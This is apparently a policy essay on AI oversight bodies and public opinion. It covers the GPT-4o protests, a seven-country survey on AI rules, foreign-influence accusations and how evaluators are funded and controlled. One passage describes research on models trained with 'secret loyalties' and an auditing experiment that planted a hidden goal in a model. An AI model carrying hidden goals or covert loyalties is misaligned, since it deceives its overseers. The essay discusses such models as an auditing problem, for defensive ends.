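An app ranking measures new downloads, not how many people use an app or what they think of it. Most people who already have ChatGPT on their phones don't need to download it again, so a less familiar app can overtake it with far fewer users. Reaching the top may also take only a small share of the population. If 200,000 downloads in a day were enough to top the US chart, for example, fewer than one American adult in a thousand could put an app there. An app can also rise because its competitors got fewer downloads that day.

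Sampling posts by hashtag creates a different problem, because people who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had no reason to post "Keep 4o." Lai's sample came from 381 accounts, while about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week in August 2025. Lai acknowledges that these accounts may not represent other users and that people may exaggerate grief or outrage for an audience.

A hashtag study also can't measure how many people saw the same news and kept quiet, because its data include only people who used the hashtag. By contrast, *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) could report comments and reactions to political advertisements on Facebook as a share of the roughly 135,000 people the ads reached.

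Searching by keyword instead of hashtag finds a wider range of people, but also many irrelevant posts. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) studied posts by Chinese users whose AI companions shut down during a change in national regulation. Two of its authors judged only 80 posts in a random sample of 200 to be relevant. The AI model they used to filter the rest missed 7.5% of those 80. The Chinese case is unusual because it combines strong attachment with state action, and this makes it hard to tell from a post whether someone is grieving for a companion or angry with a regulator.

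When OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This figure probably understates the model's popularity, because by then people had to pay for a subscription and select GPT-4o from a menu. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people. The #Keep4o posts may therefore make the protesters seem more typical than they were, but also greatly understate how many people would miss the model.

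A company could learn more by surveying a random sample of its users before and after a restriction, and asking whom they blame. The survey would have to include people who had stopped using the product, since the angriest may already have left. Outsiders cannot easily do this without the company's account records, and a company in a dispute with a regulator has a reason to publish the results only if they help its case. An oversight body could reduce the risk of selective publication by agreeing on the questions with the company in advance and having an independent pollster publish the answers.

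## Whether the public objects to foreign or international control of AI

Public opinion affects how far politicians can go in helping or resisting an AI regulator, whether foreign or domestic. To find out what kinds of AI rules people want, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

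### An experiment in seven countries

The polling company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 adults in each country, 14,239 in all, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents first rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.3, and national averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

Each respondent then compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both.

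The purpose of the rules mattered most. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, compared with 2.9 points if governments wrote the rules and 2.9 points if the rules were international. On the seven-point rating scale, the corresponding differences were only 0.22, 0.07 and 0.06.

The percentages slightly understate people's preferences, because in about 43% of pairs the two proposals had the same version of a given feature, so that feature could not affect the choice. When one proposal was national and the other international, people must have picked the international one about 53% of the time, which is a slight preference. The equivalent figure for safety over innovation is 61%.

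The results also differ widely between countries, which the averages don't show. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people chose a proposal. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
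| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

The American result for international rules is close to zero, and its 95% confidence interval of about −0.9 to 1.7 points rules out any strong average objection. Americans seem not to mind whether AI rules are national or international, but Chinese respondents objected modestly to international rules.

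Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international governance because of their countries' competitive position, as research has found with trade. That is plausible, but Chinese respondents were also the most supportive of government rule-making, so they may simply trust their own government more than an international process. Some may also have hesitated to tell a pollster that they were less supportive of government rules.

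Support also varied with the subject of the rules. International rules gained 5.0 points for warfare, but only 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. This makes sense because another country's weapons pose a threat that its workplace software does not. Government rule-making gained 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare, but had no clear advantage in the workplace. The experiment did not cover safety tests of the most powerful AI models. If people see those models as similar to weapons, their support for international rules may be closer to the warfare figure.

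Opinions about who should make the rules were also rather unstable. The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger in the last of the three subjects than in the first, which is about as large as the average effect. The preference for government over firms was 4.0 points stronger in the second subject than in the first and 2.9 points stronger in the third, which implies that it was less than one point in the first. The preference for safety did not change significantly. Many respondents apparently wanted safety from the start but worked out who should provide it while answering the questions.

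People who thought their country should cooperate with others, even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, preferred international rules to national ones. People who disagreed had almost no preference either way. Being on the left or the right made little difference.

### Why support for international rules is not consent to a foreign order

The questionnaire described international regulation as "rules agreed internationally by many countries", so respondents could reasonably assume that their own country would be among them. The national alternative was for each country to set its own rules, so no version of the experiment had one country regulating another.

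If a British agency told OpenAI to delay a model for three months because it failed a safety test, an American who heard about it would have no vote in Britain. She might use OpenAI's products or own shares in Microsoft, and she would probably hear the company's reply, and perhaps the president's, before the agency's reasons. The experiment had no named company, penalty, lost product or reply from anyone, all of which the research on backlash suggests are important. Its question was also about who should write the rules, and people may answer differently about who should inspect or punish a company.

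An international oversight body, like the one called for in a multinational appeal in September 2026, might therefore be more popular when countries create it than when it first rules against one of their companies.

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that US policy doesn't match what Americans want. Their estimates imply that Americans would choose a proposal combining safety, government authority and international rules about 60% of the time, and one combining innovation, company rule-making and national rules about 40% of the time. The researchers compare the first to the EU's AI Act, and the second resembles current US policy. But safety accounts for 16.8 points of the 20-point gap, and having international rather than national rules accounts for only 0.4. Americans may well want rules similar to Europe's, but these results don't show that they want Europeans to enforce them.

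### Whom people trust to regulate and test AI

Unlike the conjoint experiment, the Pew Research Center's survey for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) named specific regulators. Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted each one to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country and 47% had little or no trust in it.

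Being foreign cannot be the main problem for a regulator if people trust the EU almost twice as much as they trust China. The gap fits Terman's argument that criticism is more persuasive from a friend than from a rival. But several of the 25 countries belong to the EU, so it is not fully foreign to their citizens. And a Kenyan who says they trust the EU to regulate AI may mean that it will do a good job in Europe, without wanting it to regulate companies in Nairobi.

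In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests on AI systems, a larger share than wanted the government or the companies to do it. This is encouraging for private evaluators such as METR, though the survey did not specify the experts' nationality or who would pay them. Support may also weaken once someone has to decide which experts are independent.

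Pew varied the regulator but not the rule, while Lundgren and Tallberg varied the rule without naming a regulator, so neither study measured how much support for a rule depends on who imposes it.

### Washington's campaign against EU digital rules

Since early 2025 the US government has treated European regulation of American technology companies as an attack on the United States. That February, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that America would not accept foreign governments tightening their control of its technology companies. Later that month, Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and fines.

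In December 2025, the European Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One charge was that X's blue verification badges misled users. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack by foreign governments on the American people. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the law, and accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans.

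Rubio's response looks like blame shifting by a government on a company's behalf, because it turned a question about verification badges into one about national independence. But not all of the American criticism is blame shifting. The law also covers how platforms handle illegal content, and someone who thinks it encourages censorship would presumably object just as much if Congress had passed it.

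It is unclear whether the campaign changed American opinion. The seven-country survey took place in the same month as the fine and the travel bans, and Americans still showed no general aversion to international AI rules. They may have become more hostile to the EU in particular, but the survey had no questions about that.

European opinion of the US government was already poor. In a nine-country poll by Cluster17 for the journal *Le Grand Continent*, published that December, 48% of respondents considered Trump an enemy of Europe. People may hold that view of Trump because of tariffs or Ukraine, without caring about digital rules. The Israeli and Chinese studies of foreign pressure suggest that American demands would make Europeans more attached to their rules. Germans preferred safety to innovation by 21 points in the conjoint experiment, but without an earlier survey for comparison, it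 is impossible to tell whether American pressure contributed.

### Chinese experts at the US Capitol

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel at the Capitol on the existential threat of AI, and two of the four speakers came from China. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and advises China's State Council. Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue rejected the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race and argued for "safe zones" of cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for inviting the Chinese experts.

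The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) makes the fullest case against the panel, calling it the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. The institute is an advocacy group that wants the United States to lead in computing infrastructure. It shows that both men have often appeared in Chinese state media, where Xue has criticised US restrictions on chip exports.

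Xue's position is a good reason to be sceptical of his criticism of export controls, since China would benefit from their removal, but a weaker reason to reject his claims about AI safety, which other experts can check. The audience knew who the speakers were, so the event was not covert. The Bitcoin Policy Institute itself accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate over AI safety, which would require Chinese participants.

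The institute also connects the panel to a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would pause the construction of AI data centres. Sanders introduced the bill a month before the panel, so the panel cannot have inspired it. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, makes a similar connection and calls Sanders's efforts "even more reprehensible" in light of Chinese influence operations against data centres. Both the institute and Rosen conflate the dispute about whether advanced AI is dangerous with a separate one about where to build large data centres that use a lot of electricity.

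### Foreign influence and data centres

Opposition to data centres does not measure support for AI safety oversight. Someone may oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on water supplies and have no opinion about testing AI models, while an engineer who wants strict tests may have no objection to a data centre nearby. The dispute is still useful because it shows what happens when companies and politicians attribute criticism of AI to a foreign enemy.

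Roth, an editor at the media watchdog Project Censored, reports that 71% of Americans in a 2026 Gallup poll opposed building an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. Majorities of both Democrats (75%) and Republicans (63%) opposed a data centre.

Industry groups have blamed some of this on China. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reports that the groups could not say how many hostile posts came from China or its proxies. Their examples came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and some repeated real news stories. One Facebook page, "Indiana Life", had 44,000 followers and was run from Bangladesh. The page is deceptive, but its operators may be seeking advertising money rather than working for a government.

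The Bitcoin Policy Institute makes three accusations, and they are not equally strong.

- Chinese and Russian state media have criticised American data centres. They did so under their own names, so this is easy to verify.
- Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, funds left-wing US groups that oppose American AI infrastructure. A *New York Times* investigation in 2023 found that his network's content closely follows Chinese government positions. But people can share a government's opinions without taking its orders, and the institute acknowledges that prosecutors have charged none of the groups as foreign agents.
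- Foreign billionaires, mainly Swiss and British, have given money to groups that campaign against data centres. The institute cites an estimate that 12 such groups received over $39 million from foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish. This money may deserve scrutiny, but it is poor evidence of Chinese influence.

The institute also suspects coordination because Sanders introduced his bill only 107 days after more than 230 organisations signed a letter demanding a moratorium. But campaigners write such letters to get a bill, and three and a half months is not unusually fast when a senator already agrees with them.

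OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) provides better evidence about covert Chinese activity. OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first posed as Americans and produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The second criticised US tariffs and technology policy, and appeared to belong to a network that also falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

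Neither campaign seems to have persuaded many people. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" from the data-centre operation, meaning little spread beyond the operators' own accounts. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in the lowest category on a scale of how far influence operations spread, and most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement.

OpenAI needs data centres and was a target of the campaigns, so it had reasons to exaggerate the threat. This makes its admission that they had little reach more believable. However, it can only investigate operations that use its products. OpenAI notes in its report that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models running on local computers, which it cannot monitor, so other campaigns may have reached more people.

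State media activity also looks small. Roth describes a July 2026 report in which the risk consultancy Alethea counted about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June. That is roughly four a day across the three countries. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum nevertheless said that some of the propaganda was working.

There were real foreign propaganda operations, but there is no good evidence that they caused the opposition to data centres. Even Rosen concedes that Beijing's campaign seems to have had little effect. Propaganda would also have to explain a very large change in opinion. In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, support for building new ones fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026, according to figures that the Bitcoin Policy Institute cites from the *Washington Post*. Virginians have had ample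 opportunity to see the buildings and their own electricity bills.

### The Justice Department's warning

President Trump went further than the industry groups, extending the accusation of foreign involvement from local opponents of data centre construction to people worried about AI safety. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He said that people who say AI will destroy the world and people who don't want a data centre in their neighbourhood both served "a Bad and Evil Cause".

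Two days later, the Justice Department reminded the public that anyone who acts for a foreign government without declaring it may face prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, presents the reminder as a threat against AI's critics, but he infers the connection to AI from the timing and from Trump's posts. He acknowledges that the reminder does not identify any particular protests.

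The law is also narrower than his article suggests. Mondaq's *FARA's Future*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, explains the two statutes that the department cited. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people to register if they try to influence US policy or opinion at the order, request or direction of a foreign government, company or individual. The other, Section 951, makes it a crime to act as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general. Neither law prohibits the activity itself.

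Klippenstein omits the requirement to be a foreign power's agent when writing that anyone who furthers that power's "goals" in public must notify the government. According to The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, the department's notice applied to demonstrations only where people take part as a foreign power's agents, and the department promised to respect free speech. A woman in Indiana who protests against a data centre because of her electricity bill does not become China's agent because the Chinese government would also like to stop it.

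The long passages in Mondaq's *DOJ Reminds Public Of Penalties For Unregistered Foreign Agents* do not mention AI or data centres. WilmerHale treats the DOJ's warning as part of a wider revival of foreign-agent enforcement, including the prosecution of a Californian mayor who had helped run a website for Chinese officials.

AI's critics still have some reason to worry. In June, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts against American AI infrastructure and complained that nobody in Singham's network had faced charges under FARA. *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs* (Izant and Turgeon, 2026) also discusses what the department's warning could mean for demonstrations. The warning may deter people the law doesn't cover, since they may not check its definition of an agent before deciding whether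 to protest.

An American evaluator that lobbied Congress for stricter AI rules at a foreign agency's request might have to register under FARA, even if it already wanted those rules. Testing a model for that agency is different from trying to change US policy, but an evaluator that does both would be wise to keep the two separate.

### How to test the effect of a foreign label

None of the polls and experiments described here measures whether calling AI oversight "foreign" reduces support for it. Liou's experiment in India comes fairly close, but it was not about AI and did not separate the effect of the government's reply from that of the sanctions.

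A better test would use the same safety finding throughout. Americans could read about an evaluator who found that an American company's unreleased model could help criminals attack hospital computers, and who recommended delaying its release by three months. The researchers would randomly describe the evaluator as American or British. They would also vary whether an official replied by disputing the test on technical grounds or by saying that the evaluator was serving foreign interests. Everyone would then say whether they supported the delay.

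Both groups need to read a reply, because any denial might reduce support. If the researchers compared the accusation of foreign interference with no reply, they could not tell whether the word "foreign" caused any drop in support. The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Evaluator | Support after a technical reply | Support after the foreign accusation |
|---|---|---|
| American | 65% | 60% |
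| British | 62% | 52% |

Here the accusation costs the American evaluator five points and the British one ten. The extra damage from actually being foreign is

$$(62-52)-(65-60)=5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The result for the American evaluator would matter just as much, because Trump, Cotton and the industry groups have mostly accused Americans. If the accusation worked equally well against both evaluators, hiring only local staff would not protect an oversight body.

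Such an experiment would have to be large. When about half of the respondents support the delay, the standard error of the extra damage is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of people who read each version. Detecting a five-point difference four times out of five would require about 3,100 people per version, or 12,500 in all. Adding a Chinese evaluator would help to separate distrust of foreigners in general from distrust of a rival, but it would require another 6,200 people.

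The researchers should also report the results separately for Republicans and Democrats, because their reactions to an accusation from Trump might cancel out. Some respondents could then read a correction saying that investigators had found no sign of foreign direction. If their support recovered, evaluators would have a good reason to publish their funding and contracts in advance. The researchers could ask everyone again a month later, when many may remember the accusation but not the correction.

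Roth worries that critics of AI will censor themselves to avoid being called foreign agents. If he is right, the accusation could weaken oversight without changing anyone's opinion, because fewer people would come forward with complaints. Even a well-designed survey of the public would miss this effect. To measure it, researchers would have to show the same accusation to AI company employees, academics and campaigners, and ask whether they would still sign a public letter or speak to a foreign evaluator.

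## What makes an AI oversight body credible to those it oversees

An AI oversight body can learn from the research on foreign pressure only to the extent that an AI company under investigation behaves like a government under sanctions. Unlike a government, a company has no nation to defend, and its users can switch to a competitor in minutes. Many of its overseers also come from its own country, so it can't easily call them foreign.

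### How far a company resembles a state

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can easily leave an organisation have less reason to stay and fight over how it is run. A programmer who loses access to one AI model can switch to another far more easily than an Israeli who resents the EU's labels can change nationality. People should therefore rally behind companies less often than behind governments, and even rallies behind governments were the least certain effect in the research on sanctions. The most likely exceptions are products that people feel attached to, such as GPT-4o, and companies that a government treats as national champions.

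An accused company can shift blame, as a country can, if it has an audience that can protect it, such as a senator, its investors or its own staff. A friendly government can also present a penalty as an attack on the nation, as Marco Rubio did after the EU fined X. A start-up without political allies in Washington would find this much harder.

Unlike governments, companies can leave a regulator's territory, as Meta did when it kept a Llama model out of the EU, though they lose sales by doing so. They can also often choose who inspects them. OpenAI can let an evaluator's agreement lapse, an option Hungary did not have with the European Commission. METR's admitted leniency suggests that letting companies choose their inspectors can weaken oversight without any backlash.

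Employees are the closest equivalent of a domestic opposition.

| Finding about states | Does it plausibly carry over to AI companies? |
|---|---|
| People become hostile to the outsider | Yes for staff, who deal with the overseer; less for users, who may not know who acted |
| People rally behind their leader | Rarely, unless a government takes up the company's cause |
| People grow more attached to the disputed policy | Possibly, among staff who made the decision under attack |
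| Targets resist when they expect punishment whatever they do | Yes, since a company can make this calculation as easily as a state |
| People accept a penalty more readily after a domestic complaint | Probably, if the complaint comes from staff or customers |
| Criticism from a friend works better than criticism from a rival | Yes for foreign regulators, unclear for private evaluators |

These are judgements about similarity, and nobody appears to have tested them on an AI company. Fair treatment is the only one of these ideas with some evidence from ordinary businesses. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found in *Trust and Compliance* (1994) that compliance at Australian nursing homes improved after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had trusted them. But the inspectors may have been more likely to trust managers who already intended to improve.

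### Who controls the overseer

The best evidence that it matters who appoints and pays an overseer comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with more than 400 factories. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

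The researchers made these changes together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the money alone. A second team can also remeasure smoke, while specialists still disagree about how to measure whether an AI model is dangerous. But the experiment involved real companies and inspectors, unlike most of the evidence on backlash.

| Body | Who appoints its leaders or members | Who pays | How it gets access | Who decides what to publish | Can it punish? |
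|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Commerce Department, with White House intervention | US government | Voluntary agreements | The administration, which halted publication in June 2026 | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | UK government | UK government | Voluntary agreements | The institute, within limits agreed with developers | No |
| METR | Its own board | Donors | The developer's permission | METR, after the developer asks for redactions | No |
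| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU | Legal powers | European Commission | Yes, the Commission can fine |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | EU | Through the AI Office | The panel advises the Office | No |
| Hassabis's proposed industry body | Undecided, but its board would include independent experts | AI companies | Leading companies would have to submit new models | Undecided | Undecided |
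| UN scientific panel | UN member states | Three governments and a private fund | Mostly published evidence | The panel, though the influence of states is unclear | No |

### A government tester stops publishing

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI's new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A European official might reasonably hesitate to rely on a favourable test result from a body whose job includes defending American companies from European regulation.

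CAISI cannot force a company to hand over a model or delay a release, so its influence depends on whether companies and officials respect its work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the administration sidelined the centre in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

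Officials said the halt would last while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Five months later the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Associated Press' sources were two anonymous former officials. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises an October story in The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. That story fits the former officials' account, but it also relied on an unnamed official.

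Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others hoped the move would bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, because working closer to the president may give testers more influence over decisions but make their conclusions less credible to everyone else. The centre did not have much influence when it was further from the White House. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Fable 5 order, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected what happened.

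The government's testing rules are also secret. The executive order allows developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had completed the framework in August without disclosing the document or the measures it would use. Without seeing the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats Anthropic, which it has fought with, the same way as xAI. Tyler's research suggests that people care a great deal about such neutrality.

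OpenAI told officials that the centre's power was worth preserving and later asked policymakers to give the centre more money. However, OpenAI may also have preferred a civilian tester it knew to security officials who might delay a release.

The UK's AI Security Institute also lacks direct regulatory powers and has close ties to politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former official from the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director. Yet developers appear to give its work more weight. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from the American centre.

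Funding may explain much of this difference. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget according to the Associated Press and a little over a sixth according to Transformer. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The documents are an incomplete record because companies decide which findings to list. Still, the comparison suggests that an overseer can be close to government and keep developers' respect if it does useful technical work.

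Some critics want an evaluator outside the executive branch. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worry about "secret loyalties", meaning models trained to covertly serve a particular person or group. The executive branch has good reasons to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but not to itself. It can also use contracts, export licences and antitrust cases against developers. The three propose a technical team that would report to Congress, perhaps in a revived Office of Technology Assessment.

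They also think companies might welcome this, because a company under pressure to build in a secret loyalty could reply that independent testers would find it. This is a good argument for cooperation, since the overseer would protect the company from someone it fears more. But an overseer would not necessarily be safer in Congress, which stopped funding the original Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after Republicans won control. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Republicans might therefore dismiss a new congressional evaluator as partisan.

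### Inspectors inside the company

An embedded evaluator can see things that an outside tester misses. Amodei wants such evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety practices and to report incidents of AI misbehaviour, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Dillingham and his co-authors describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. The auditors who could examine the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

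Despite their commitments, Anthropic and OpenAI can still limit what evaluators see and dispense with their assessments, according to the Associated Press. An evaluator working inside a company may therefore be better informed than a government tester but just as easy to remove. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

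Legal powers don't always keep overseers who work inside a company independent of it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report found that supervisors had often deferred to the banks and had been reluctant to speak up. METR's staff have social ties to the people they would assess, and might find it harder to stay detached than these supervisors, who were public officials backed by the state.

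The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September has a similar problem. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and would aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the accord repeats the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The companies could instead pay the auditors through a common fund and have somebody else choose them.

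A fixed term would make it harder to remove an embedded evaluator who had just found a problem. The agreement could also require the company to explain publicly why it ended an assessment early, and let the evaluator publish a list of the records they requested but did not receive. Rotating evaluators regularly might prevent friendships from affecting their judgement, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works. Nobody has tested these measures in an AI company.

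### Legal powers in Europe and an industry body in America

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal power to demand documents and access to a model, so its inquiries do not depend on a developer's invitation. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

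The law also contains several of the features that might reduce backlash. A company that builds its product on another developer's model can complain to the Office about that developer. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert the Office to a dangerous model. The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response before imposing a fine, which the developer can then challenge in court.

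But the Commission chooses the experts, runs the investigation and sets the fine, so a critic can describe the panel as part of the prosecution. Müller's proposed commission would have the same weakness if its findings triggered penalties. For American developers, the Office is also a foreign regulator, whatever its procedures. Its fairness may matter more to European customers and companies' lawyers than to American politicians.

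Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American alternative in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms that writes and enforces rules for them. AI companies would pay for the new organisation, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Leading developers would have to submit new models for testing before release.

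Developers could hardly dismiss such a body as ignorant of their work, and it could probably afford good researchers. Others would have more reason to doubt it. Several Republican-leaning analysts called the proposal regulatory capture, and David Sacks warned of a cartel and said each company should act alone. A competitor that had to pay for tests designed by Google and OpenAI might well agree.

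FINRA's independence comes partly from the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator of financial markets, must approve its rules, as the law professor Andrew Tuch points out. An AI version would also need a law, if only to protect companies from accusations of colluding against competitors. Even with public supervision, FINRA and its predecessor missed repeated warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, who was running a $7 billion fraud, as a FINRA review found in 2009. Investors had already lost their savings by then, but publishing the review probably helped FINRA's credibility more than silence would have.

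### A scientific panel appointed by governments

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess evidence, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for global warming. The panel cannot inspect or punish anyone. The Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General, António Guterres. The United States voted against the appointments and called the panel an overreach by the UN. It objected before the panel had reported anything, so better evidence would not have answered the objection.

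Members of the UN panel include employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Guterres said all members would serve as private individuals, independent of any government, company or institution, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. Outsiders have no easy way to check whether members act independently.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel has not shown how it protects its independence. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but has not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions, and it has published no declarations of members' interests. They stress that these gaps are not evidence of capture. They also criticize the panel's preliminary report for using a lot of evidence from developers even though it warns against relying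 on developers' assessments of their own systems.

In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN would have been more credible if it had disclosed the ties before a journalist asked about them, although a conflict doesn't prove that money changed a finding.

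Independence from governments may be harder than independence from donors. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and Tucker and colleagues ask whether the AI panel's work will be approved in a similar way. This makes it awkward for a government to disown the conclusions later, but it also lets governments soften them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* presents this as a balance every scientific panel must strike, because politicians ignore scientists who disregard political realities and the public distrusts those who seem to follow orders.

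### The call for an international institution

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal for tighter control of the most advanced AI models. They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

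Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission among the signatories. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names, but two of them are Finnish, which makes 20 countries and the Commission. This discrepancy matters less than the absence of the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India, because nearly all the leading developers are based in countries that did not sign.

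One signatory was William Ruto, now president of Kenya, who rose to national office while attacking the International Criminal Court as foreign interference. He may see AI as a different kind of problem, so his signature isn't necessarily hypocritical. But Kenya has no leading AI developer, and it is easier to support international inspections of other countries' developers.

The call is not binding, creates no agency and defines no capability thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues for enforcing existing European law and laws against computer attacks, with large fines or prison sentences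 for executives. His plan would be faster, but it relies on the kind of pressure that can be counterproductive, according to the backfire account.

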